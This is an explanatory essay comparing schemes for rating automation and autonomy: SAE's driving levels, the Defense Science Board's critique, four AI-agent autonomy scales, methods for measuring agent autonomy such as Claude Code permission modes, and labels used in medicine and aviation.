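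Under SAE International's standard, a feature designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary, so the number may describe unsupervised driving that the car has never done on a public road. According to Section 8.1, the standard imposes no requirements and does not rate how well a system performs. A high level is therefore no evidence of safety, and it would be equally wrong to call a feature "unsafe" because it doesn't meet the definition of a certain level.

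Assigning levels this way makes sense because a driver has to know before setting off whether to watch the road. If levels depended on performance, the driver's duties would change whenever the software made a mistake, possibly without the driver knowing.

A manufacturer also cannot choose any level it likes. SAE International gives the example of a feature labelled Level 4 that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over after a failure, which makes it Level 3. Facts about the design can therefore show that a claimed level is wrong, although no set of tests can conclusively confirm one. This gives buyers little protection, because they rarely see the design documents and use of the standard is voluntary.

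Some AI researchers do measure levels. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. An outsider can check such a level by running the tests, but the level depends on the threshold. The same agent might reach complexity 4 with a threshold of 50% and only complexity 2 with a threshold of 90%.

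A scale that measures capability does not show whether an agent's owner insists on approving every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Both definitions are reasonable, but "Level 4" can then mean either that the agent passed difficult tests or that the developer chose to leave the user little to do. According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a buyer may mistake a test result for a description of how much supervision the product needs.

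### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

A Defense Science Board task force reviewed many of the studies on levels of autonomy that the US Department of Defense had funded. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), called the levels "counter-productive" and recommended that the department abandon them.

Section 3.2 of the report traces the problem to misreadings of Sheridan's early work, which described how a person and a machine interact at a given point in a mission. Later users read the levels as stages of increasing difficulty, assumed that a vehicle operates at one level, and turned the list into a development roadmap. In the task force's view, this led engineers to add functions to the computer to reach the next level, when they should have asked which combination of human and machine would best carry out the mission. The resulting designs were brittle, meaning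 they coped badly with situations nobody had planned for, and the services had to fill the gaps with more people.

The task force also argued that a mission involves many functions at once, each of which may divide work differently between human and computer, so a system can be at several levels simultaneously. It wrote that there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous ...", and complained that talk of levels made commanders fear machines acting without limits. It also complained that the services had wasted time and money reconciling competing definitions.

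In a briefing on the study, the task force's chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, told the department to replace levels with a framework that looks at each design from three perspectives:

- **The people involved.** A drone's operator, the leader of its team and the mission commander make different decisions, and a computer might help with any of them.
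- **The phase of the mission.** A computer might handle takeoff and landing while people take over the middle of the mission, when targets or weather may change.
- **The trade-offs.** Handing more work to a computer can improve one part of a system at the expense of another.

The task force identified five such trade-offs:

| Trade-off | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Best results in expected situations or resilience in unexpected ones | The system copes badly with surprises |
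| Efficiency or thoroughness in planning | The system sticks to a plan that no longer fits |
| Centralized or distributed decisions | Coordination becomes expensive |
| A local or a global view | People receive too much data and decide more slowly |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Cooperation between people and machines breaks down |

The Predator drone shows why the task force wanted designers to look beyond the vehicle. According to the Defense Science Board, the Predator collected so much more data that the military needed 30 percent more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. An autonomy level for the aircraft would not reveal this, because the extra work was done on the ground.

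The report is persuasive about how the military misused levels, but it rests on the judgment of a twelve-member panel. The panel did not compare programs that used levels with similar programs that did not, so it could not show that levels caused the brittle designs. Some of those designs might be the result of urgent wartime deployment, which the report also lists as a cause of many problems. The proposed framework also has a narrower purpose than a levels scheme, because it helps people who design and buy complex systems ask better questions but doesn't give drivers a short answer about whether to keep watching the road.

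The task force described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to broad delegation with high-level supervision. But it objected to dividing that continuum into fixed steps and assigning one step to a whole vehicle for a whole mission.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, later had a similar argument. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal's special issue that opened with David Kaber's collection of criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for a system's results. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that Kaber had not gone far enough. They doubt that levels predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex workplaces. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels,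 20 Years After*, defended the approach and argued that changes to the underlying model could address some of Kaber's concerns. This dispute is about whether levels help engineers design systems, and a scheme that fails at that could still help a driver or a lawmaker.

### The case for keeping one scale

The six SAE levels are easy to remember, and they have given engineers in different companies and countries a common vocabulary. SAE International calls them a "useful short-hand that saves considerable time and effort". The shorthand doesn't have to contain every detail. In the interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), a speaker for the standard compares J3016 to a constitution, which stays general while other groups write more specific definitions consistent with it.

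At a 2023 workshop, seven European experts told Kim and colleagues that carmakers already refer to the levels in advertising and when setting broad goals for new models, then switch to specific features during development. Policymakers, they said, use the levels to explain the technology to the public but turn to specific features and requirements when they draft rules. Seven experts are too few to show how common these practices are. The owner's manuals that Kim and colleagues examined, including those for Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, did not use the levels. Kim and colleagues criticize the scale, but they also say it has clearly helped communication and that a better scheme is "far from straightforward".

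A single scale also suits lawmakers, because a rule must either apply to a system or not. A statute can simply cover "Level 3 and above", whereas a profile with several dimensions needs a cutoff for each one and a rule for combining them. The threshold works fairly well for cars because the line between Levels 2 and 3 corresponds to a simple test, whether the driver must watch the road. Lawmakers could therefore write that test into the statute instead of the level number.

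Much of the criticism doesn't apply to a scale with only one dimension. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents only by the user's role, from operator at the bottom to observer at the top. No one has to choose how to weight different dimensions, and a higher level always means a less involved user. The other risks remain. A user may be an observer for one function and an approver for another, buyers may think that observing is better, and the level depends on what the developer intended.

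A scale with one dimension also leaves a lot out. Presgraves objects that this one treats autonomy as a choice about the user interface for a particular task, and so does not capture whether a system keeps acting on its own between tasks. A scale of user involvement doesn't need to capture that, but the omission becomes a problem when readers see "levels of autonomy" in the title and expect the number to cover everything "autonomy" can mean.

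## How the main scales for AI agents rank tools and agents

Four scales for AI agents, published between 2023 and 2025, all begin with software that helps a person and end with software that works alone. They use different criteria for the levels in between, so the same coding agent can rank in the lower half of one scale and near the top of another.

### From tool to agent in "Levels of AGI"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out the "Levels of AGI", which rate how well an AI system performs compared with skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. They rate autonomy separately, by the part the AI plays when a person works with it. In simplified form:

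| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching on paper |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Grammar checker |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when someone calls on it | Code-generating model |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program |
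| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistant that acts alone |

Assistive tools occupy Level 1 and, as most people understand the term, much of Level 2. Only the top level is called "agent", so most products sold as AI agents rank below it. Lassiter and Bent reproduce the scale and add a note that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

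This scale measures both automation and autonomy. From Level 1 to Level 2, the AI mainly does more of the work. From Level 2 to Level 4, it gains initiative. At Level 2 a person has to call on it, and by Level 4 it leads. At Level 3 it also helps set the goals.

The protein-folding example fits this poorly. A biologist who submits a sequence and gets back a predicted structure is using the software for one task, which sounds like Level 2. The software seems to be at Level 4 because it does that task well.

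That is awkward because Morris and colleagues want to keep skill and autonomy separate. They write that greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy levels but does not determine which level people choose. For instance, a driving school may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are widely available. Morris and colleagues expect the uneven chatbots of 2023 to work in the consultant role, but they expect the agent role to require an AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at most tasks. They also assume that a Level 5 agent can identify when to consult people.

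### Who decides the program's next step

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of a program's course the AI model decides. At the lowest level, the developer has fixed every step in advance, and the model only supplies some output along the way. A shop's email system could be at any of the five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | In the shop's email system |
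|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The model drafts a reply and the program displays it |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | The model sends a message to "complaints" or "orders" |
| Tool call | Which prepared function to run, and with what inputs | The model looks up order 4471 |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order, and when to stop | The model checks the order, contacts the courier and issues a refund |
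| Fully autonomous agent | Which new functions to create | The model writes and runs a new program to find similar complaints |

An assistive tool such as a grammar checker is usually a simple processor, and agents begin at the fourth level.

The scale mainly measures autonomy, in the sense of choosing the means to a goal, and largely ignores automation. For example, a program might send ten thousand contracts through a language model overnight and save the translations. It would do nearly all of a translator's work but stay at the lowest level, because the model doesn't influence what the program does next.

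Mitchell and colleagues write that a higher level means less input from the user and less code from the developer. The two often go together, but not always. A multi-step agent that asks for permission before every step is still a multi-step agent, even though it needs constant input from its user.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes building systems at the top level. It argues that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that an AI with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control altogether. It prefers "semi-autonomous" systems, over which people keep some control.

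"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines full autonomy in two ways, and the number of existing products its objection covers depends on which definition one uses. Its table requires only that the model creates and executes new code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely. Its introduction gives a narrower definition, writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment.

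### Counting automated tasks

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. But their levels, adapted from the driving scale, depend mostly on how many tasks a system performs. An A.0 system depends entirely on its "principal", the person or people it acts for. An A.1 system can perform a single automated task. An A.2 system can perform a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. An A.3 system performs most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 system performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system performs all tasks without oversight.

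Counting the tasks a system performs measures its automation, so a payroll program that handles every monthly payroll task by fixed rules would rank above an agent that does only one task, finding cheaper suppliers, but works out for itself how to do it. The levels also depend on human oversight and, at A.4, on operating conditions, so moving up one level can mean more tasks, less supervision or fewer limits on operating conditions.

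A grammar checker would be at about A.1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, because people have to start each task and check the answers. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools at A.3 and a Waymo driverless car at A.4.

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is at A.3 like Claude, although the two have little else in common. It picks every move itself, while people start and end the games and deal with technical problems.

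Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish such systems with three more scales, which rate a system's effect on its surroundings ("efficacy"), the complexity of its goals and its generality. They score AlphaGo 1, 2 and 1 on these scales, and Claude 3, 4 and 3. The ability to generate new goals is at the top of the goal complexity scale, not the autonomy scale, so a system could reach "full autonomy" without ever choosing a goal.

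### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* with one agent that keeps the same model, tools and computer throughout. It always gets the same request, to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes:

- At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes a report when asked.
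- At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the research but asks for advice on directions and sources. The user can comment or pause the work, but may have no way to take over.
- At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off.
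- At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

Assistive tools belong at Level 1, where Feng, McDonald and Zhang place "copilot" products such as Microsoft Copilot. They call systems at all five levels "agents", but Level 2 is the first at which the software works on tasks of its own. OpenAI's web-browsing agent is at Level 2, despite being called "Operator".

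On this scale, a more autonomous agent is one that needs people less. Agents at higher levels often also do more of the work and decide more about how to do it, because planning passes from the user to the agent between Levels 1 and 3. But a simple program that runs unattended can also rank high. At Level 5, the top level, the agent has no way to consult people, whereas the fully autonomous agent at the top of Morris and colleagues' scale can recognize when to consult them.

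Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates" as one use for their levels. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at, say, Level 3 and no higher. An outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the agent got a new tool or moved to a new environment, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

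Developers could check the certificates when combining agents. A team of Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or debug it.

Certificates could also improve risk assessment. Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn money online by itself, while a Level 4 agent can do so only after its user clicks "approve". A safety test that counts only unaided success would flag the first agent and pass the second, although the risks are similar. The example is a good reason to examine how agents involve their users, but it also shows that an agent at a lower level can be little safer.

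### One coding agent on four scales

A coding agent might edit files freely but ask before running commands. The "accept edits" mode in Anthropic's Claude Code is close to this. It automatically approves file edits and basic file operations, including deletion, while other tools still need permission, according to Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*.

None of the four papers rates exactly this agent. The table gives the most natural reading of each scale and the best alternative.

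| Scale | Most natural level | Why | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Level 4, expert | The agent leads and the user gives feedback | Level 2, because the agent starts only when someone calls on it |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent, fourth of five | The model decides which steps to take and when to stop | Fully autonomous agent, because the model writes code that then runs |
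| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3, intermediate autonomy | The agent does most tasks but needs input on critical ones | A.2, if the user must stay ready to take over |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | Level 4, approver | The user mainly signs off on commands | Level 2, because the user can edit the same files and take over |

The levels differ partly because a change to the agent can move it on one scale but not on the other. Suppose the developer replaces the agent's free choice of steps with a fixed routine: read the error message, edit one file, ask to run the test, stop. The agent falls to "tool call" on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because the model no longer controls the order of the steps. Its level on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale stays the same, because the user still only approves commands.

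The scales also differ in how they treat human approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define one of their levels by it, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count it as one kind of input on critical decisions. Mitchell and colleagues' levels do not account for it, so it is unclear whether a model "executes" code that runs only after a person approves it.

Finally, the agent follows different rules for files and commands. Feng, McDonald and Zhang write that a Level 1 agent may propose actions but does not carry them out until the user approves. This agent handles commands exactly that way, but its file editing fits a much higher level.

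### Measuring autonomy from code and tests

Disputes like these would matter less if someone could measure an agent's autonomy. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* by reading the code that runs an agent, without running the agent itself. This is cheaper than testing the agent and avoids the harm it might do during a test.

They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

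| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited access to the internet, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the computer it runs on |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Agents interact without a set end |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
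| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Much of this is visible in a few settings. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks a person after every step, keeps going until told to stop, or never asks.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest autonomy score for actions, and seven got it for never consulting the user. A high score on one attribute did not always come with high scores on the others. GPT-Academic always consulted its user but got the highest score for actions, environment and orchestration. Composio had a fixed order of interactions, but it never consulted its user and ran code outside the protected environment that AutoGen provides by default. Assigning either application a single level would therefore depend on which attributes counted most.

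Cihon and colleagues measure agreement among the three raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.64 overall, which they call substantial, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are easy to miss in the code. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because what an agent can do is central to its risk.

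The method also treats very different approvals alike. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that first tries several search tools by itself, and they conclude that it may depend on the actions involved. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemistry, suggests reporting a rate alongside the level:

R_H = N_gate / N_decision

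The rate is N_gate divided by N_decision, where N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in a piece of work and N_gate is the number of points at which a person must step in. Suppose two laboratory agents have the same level and each face 20 such decisions, but one must stop for a person 4 times and the other 15 times. Their rates are 0.2 and 0.75. The rate shows this difference, although someone still has to decide which decisions are consequential.

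Feng, McDonald and Zhang object that code does not show how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is a Level 5 agent. Otherwise, a user gives it a little more help at each step, first by approving or rejecting actions and then by giving advice, until it reaches the threshold. The least help it needs to reach the threshold determines its level.

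This test would reveal a lot about how much help an agent needs. But the result would also depend on the agent's capability, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang wanted to separate from autonomy. If a developer designed a weak agent to run entirely alone, it would fail the first round and get a low level, or no level if it had no way to accept help.

### Autonomy in actual use

How much freedom people give an agent is a separate question, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines in Claude Code and in other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models.

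In Claude Code, the researchers timed each "turn", from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models could have handled more freedom than users had been giving them.

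Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same job sooner without becoming less independent.

Experience also changed how people supervised the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those who had reached 750. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so counting only approvals understates how much they supervise. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking each action in advance and step in when something goes wrong.

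Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual tool uses by other companies' agents for autonomy, from 1 to 10. Routine checks of whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0, automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9. A timer could send the reminders, so the high scores seem to reflect the absence of human instructions more than freedom to choose. Anthropic's informal definition of high autonomy includes both the absence of instructions and freedom to choose, which makes a high score hard to interpret.

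The scores also warrant caution because a model assigned them and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and because Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring autonomy in the sense of deciding what to do and how to do it. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run.

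On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when users kept most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

These two percentages are more informative than a single level because they show that people left Claude most of the decisions about how to do the work but made most of the decisions about what to do themselves. The two categories overlap somewhat, since choosing an approach counts as planning but is partly a decision about how to do the work. The study also excludes sessions that ran without a person taking part, in which Claude probably made a larger share of the decisions.

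### One product at several levels

A user can move Claude Code up and down these scales in the middle of a session by changing its permission mode. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, it doesn't ask the user, and a second AI model reviews actions instead.

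A product's usual level can also change with an update. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required approval for every file edit and command. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode unless other settings apply. A rating based on the old default would mislead someone who installs the new version.

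Auto mode is also hard to place on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. The user no longer approves actions, which suggests a level near the top, but another model can still block them. Their definition of a "user" includes an AI only if it made the original request, so the reviewing model doesn't count as one.

OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex describes two separate settings, one for which files and networks the agent can access and one for when it must ask for approval. A programmer could confine Codex to one folder and let it act without asking, or give it access to the whole computer but require approval for unfamiliar commands. A scale based on the user's role ranks the first arrangement higher, although the agent could do more damage under the second if the programmer approved a bad command.

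Changing a system's instructions is sometimes enough to change its level. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) varied the standing instructions of a supply chain system according to Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels. The Level 1 instructions told the system not to take actions involving subjective judgment unless the user said so, and the Level 5 instructions told it to work independently and get past obstacles without involving anyone. Unlike permission settings, which can enforce a behavior, such instructions only encourage it.

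A level therefore describes a particular configuration, such as Claude Code in Manual mode, better than it describes a product. An autonomy certificate would only partly solve this problem. It gives the highest permitted level, so a certificate covering all of Claude Code's modes would reflect the mode that allows the most autonomy and would be a poor guide to how the agent behaves for a cautious user. Anthropic goes further and argues that even a model or system has no fixed degree of autonomy, because autonomy partly depends on the user's supervision and the product's design.

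### Which scales people use, and why they want one

Lassiter and Bent's compendium of September 2026 reproduces three of the four scales and omits Mitchell and colleagues'. It adds one from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, with four levels:

- The system only makes recommendations.
- The system acts if a person approves.
- The system acts unless a person stops it.
- The system acts without human involvement.

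The coding agent that edits freely but asks before running commands would be at the second level for commands and, if the user is watching, at the third for edits.

Inclusion in a compendium shows that researchers know a scale, but papers that apply the scale are stronger evidence of its use. Liu and colleagues used Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels to assess the risks of agents that companies build for their own use, with stricter controls at higher levels. The supply chain study used the same levels.

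*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) based its experimental conditions on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale but changed what the scale measures. In the "no autonomy" condition, the agent wrote messages for participants and waited for their approval before sending them. In the "full autonomy" condition, it wrote and sent them without approval. The conditions therefore differed in whether the agent needed approval, not in the number of automated tasks, which the original levels emphasize.

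*Agents of Chaos* (2026) placed its agents at Level 2 of a six-level scale that Mirsky published in 2025, although they sent email, managed files and ran commands by themselves. To reach Level 3, an agent must recognize when a task is beyond it and hand control to a person, which these agents could not do reliably. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, by contrast, an agent that asks for less help tends to rank higher.

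*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agent products, has a category for "autonomy & control". It states that it uses "autonomy" only to mean technical automation without a human in the loop, and it offers no general definition of the word.

All four scales were meant to be practical. Morris and colleagues hoped to give researchers a common language for comparing systems, assessing risks and tracking progress, and thought the levels for driving automation had made policy discussions clearer. Mitchell and colleagues thought some of the confusion about what agents can do came from writing that treats all agents alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warned that rules without gradations would hold very different agents to the same standard, burdening simple ones needlessly or leaving dangerous gaps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang wanted developers to choose a level deliberately and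 tell others what it was.

These are good reasons to distinguish degrees of autonomy, but they don't require one scale to cover everything. None of the four papers relies on its levels alone. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, list traits such as adaptability and proactivity separately from their levels, including how far a system pursues goals its user never specified.

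## Wording proposed to keep the two apart

Standards bodies, regulators and researchers have proposed several ways to describe a system without using one label for both automation and autonomy. Some name the task a machine performs and drop the word "autonomous". Others reserve a different word for each class of system, rate systems on separate scales, or tell people what they have to do.

The wording matters most to people who will never read the definitions behind it. They should therefore be able to tell from it what to do, and outsiders should be able to check whether the label is accurate. It should also be hard to misuse in advertising and precise enough to put in a law.

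### Naming the task

One car can have features at several levels, but SAE International has a further reason for avoiding "automated vehicle", given in section 7.2 of J3016: what the system automates is the driving, not the vehicle. A van with self-closing doors is also automated in a sense, but nobody would say that it drives itself. The phrase also hides whether a person can drive the car at all. The terms "ADS-equipped" and "ADS-operated" belong to a fuller set that also covers Levels 1 and 2:

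| Levels | System installed | System running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "Level [1 or 2] driving automation system-equipped vehicle" | "Level [1 or 2] driving automation system-engaged vehicle" |
| 3 to 5 | "Level [3, 4, or 5] ADS-equipped vehicle" | "Level [3, 4, or 5] ADS-operated vehicle" |

The last column changes from "engaged" to "operated" because a Level 2 system can be on while the driver is still operating the car. Few people will notice the difference, and "Level 2 driving automation system-engaged vehicle" is too long to use in conversation.

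The category names in the 2021 edition are easier to use. "Driver support feature", the name for Levels 1 and 2, reminds people that there is still a driver. SAE International says these features "support—but do not replace—a driver".

The name for Levels 3 to 5, "automated driving system", has a serious flaw because it is almost the same as "driving automation system", which covers Levels 1 to 5. SAE International acknowledges the similarity and advises writers to capitalize the narrower term or, better, shorten it to ADS. Capitalization doesn't help in speech. A salesperson could correctly call a Level 2 highway feature a "driving automation system", and most customers would take that to mean the car drives itself.

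Section 7.3 discourages another word, "control". Engineers use it for feedback loops, while in law "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can mean different things. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car. SAE International prefers to say who performs the driving task. It advises anyone who must use "control" to first describe its goals, inputs, processes and outputs, and who has authority over whatever the designer left open.

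That advice applies at least as well to AI agents. A vendor who promises that customers "stay in control" might mean that customers approve every action, can stop the agent, or can only read a log afterwards.

### One word for each class

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, BASt, uses three words for three kinds of driving. BASt's *User communication*, a web page for the public, defines them as follows:

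- In "assisted mode" the system supports the driver, who must constantly monitor both the system and the surroundings. BASt's examples include Tesla's Autopilot.
- In "automated mode" the driver may do other things but must be able to respond when the system asks them to take over. The example is a traffic jam system from Audi.
- In "autonomous mode" everyone on board is a passenger. The example is a bus service in the town of Monheim.

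BASt introduces the list by noting that people often use "autonomous driving" for other things, and that this has blurred its meaning. SAE International responded to the same problem by dropping the word "autonomous", whereas BASt tries to settle its meaning.

BASt's three words distinguish cars by what the people in them have to do, but they don't separate automation from autonomy. The Monheim buses do all of a driver's work on a service that somebody else planned, so "autonomous" here means highly automated. BASt also uses "automated" only for Level 3, while J3016's "automated driving system" can be at Level 3, 4 or 5.

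The American Medical Association (AMA) needed similar words for a different purpose. It maintains CPT, the set of codes that US doctors use to report their services, and insurers rely on these codes when they decide what to pay for. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, classifies medical software by what it produces. In simplified form:

| Category | What the software produces | What the doctor does |
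|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no score, classification or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, but no independent conclusion | Uses the measure in the patient's care |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that takes effect after a chance to stop it | Stops it if necessary |
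| Autonomous, Level III | Treatment decisions that take effect automatically | Reviews the results and intervenes if necessary |

Level I software is called "autonomous" because it reaches its conclusion without a doctor's involvement, even though nothing happens to the patient until a doctor agrees. This meaning is closer to deciding for itself than BASt's is, but a patient who hears that an "autonomous" program made a diagnosis may well assume that no doctor was involved at all. The AMA quotes Richard Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the categories, saying that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician".

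Under the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), assistive software detected relevant data "without analysis", while augmentative software analyzed or quantified it. But software can hardly detect anything in a heart recording without analyzing the recording. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, more than four years of applications showed that both applicants and reviewers needed a clearer boundary between the two categories.

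The new test is whether the software derives a "parameter", meaning a number or category that differs in kind from its input. This is easier to apply, but a program's category might depend on a small design choice, such as whether it prints a phrase or a number. The 2025 edition's example of assistive software was a program that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram. Under the revised text, assistive software may still report that a finding is "suggestive of" disease, but software that produces a risk score counts as augmentative.

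The people who write the codes have nevertheless adopted the categories. The AMA counts 43 codes that use them, up from one in 2021. This is good evidence that specialists can work with the words, but not that patients understand them.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, avoids "autonomous" even for systems that work alone. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning calls Level 1 "assistance to human", Level 2 "human-AI teaming" and Level 3 "advanced automation". At Level 3A, a person monitors the system remotely and can override it after an alert, while at Level 3B nobody supervises it.

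EASA's glossary adopts ISO/IEC's strict definition of autonomy, which requires a system to be able to change its own goal or domain. An aircraft system that lands a plane unsupervised cannot do this, so it does not qualify as autonomous. For "advanced automation", the glossary uses ISO/IEC's definition of "automated".

Of the three schemes, EASA's wording comes closest to keeping automation and autonomy apart, but its guidance sometimes still uses "autonomy" in the old way. It describes Level 3 as the stage at which industry seeks "more autonomy of the machine", and elsewhere uses "autonomy" to describe Level 3B.

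EASA still calls Level 3, the top level, "advanced automation", though the rest of the scheme has changed. Its paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities uses that label and lists four levels, including a new Level 0 for software that processes information without any link to a decision (EASA, 2026). In June, EASA released draft guidance that uses the same name and covers Level 3 systems for the first time (EASA, 2026).

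### Separate scales

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four kinds of work and gave each its own rating. According to EASA's summary of their model, the four kinds correspond to stages in how people process information, and each can have a low or high level of automation.

A cockpit tool might collect radar data and predict a storm's path without help, then offer the pilot two routes around the storm. The pilot picks one and flies it. Such a tool has high automation for acquiring and analyzing information, low automation for deciding and none for acting. A single level would hide that the pilot depends completely on the tool for the forecast but flies the plane without it.

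The model distinguishes kinds of automation but has no scale for autonomy, so a fixed formula and a system that invents its own method could get the same four ratings.

EASA used this model to develop its AI levels, then merged the functions back into one series. Support for acquiring or analyzing information is Level 1A, support for decisions is 1B, and systems that act automatically start at 2A. EASA permanently assigns a system the highest level it qualifies for, even if the crew uses it in a more limited way during parts of a flight. EASA needs a fixed level because it helps determine how much evidence a developer must provide before approval. The four ratings would be more informative, but a regulator would still have to turn them into one set of requirements.

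Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, do give autonomy its own scale. Working at the University of St. Gallen, they reviewed earlier schemes and found that some ask who does what, while others ask how much freedom a machine has in doing it. Their taxonomy rates both from 1 to 5:

| Level | Automation | Technical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests options, and a person decides | Predictable, and people can trace every step |
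| 2 | Acts after a person approves | Predictable, but people cannot trace every step |
| 3 | Acts unless a person vetoes | The same input can give different outputs |
| 4 | Acts, then informs a person | Also learns from experience |
| 5 | Acts without informing anyone | Also gathers new data from outside, for example from other systems |

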